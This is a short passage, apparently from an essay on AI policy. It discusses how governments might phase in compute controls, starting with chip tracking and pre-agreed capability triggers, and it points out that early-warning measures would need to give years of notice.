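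Governments could adopt such a plan in stages, starting by finding out where the chips are, which would be useful for several policies. They could also agree in advance on a measurement that would trigger stricter controls. Narayanan and Kapoor are planning an early-warning system that would identify when AI agents become capable of transforming particular fields, and it might supply such a trigger. But if the controls take three years to negotiate and build, the warning has to come at least three years before they are needed. Nobody has yet shown that any of the measures tried in 2026 can give that much notice.
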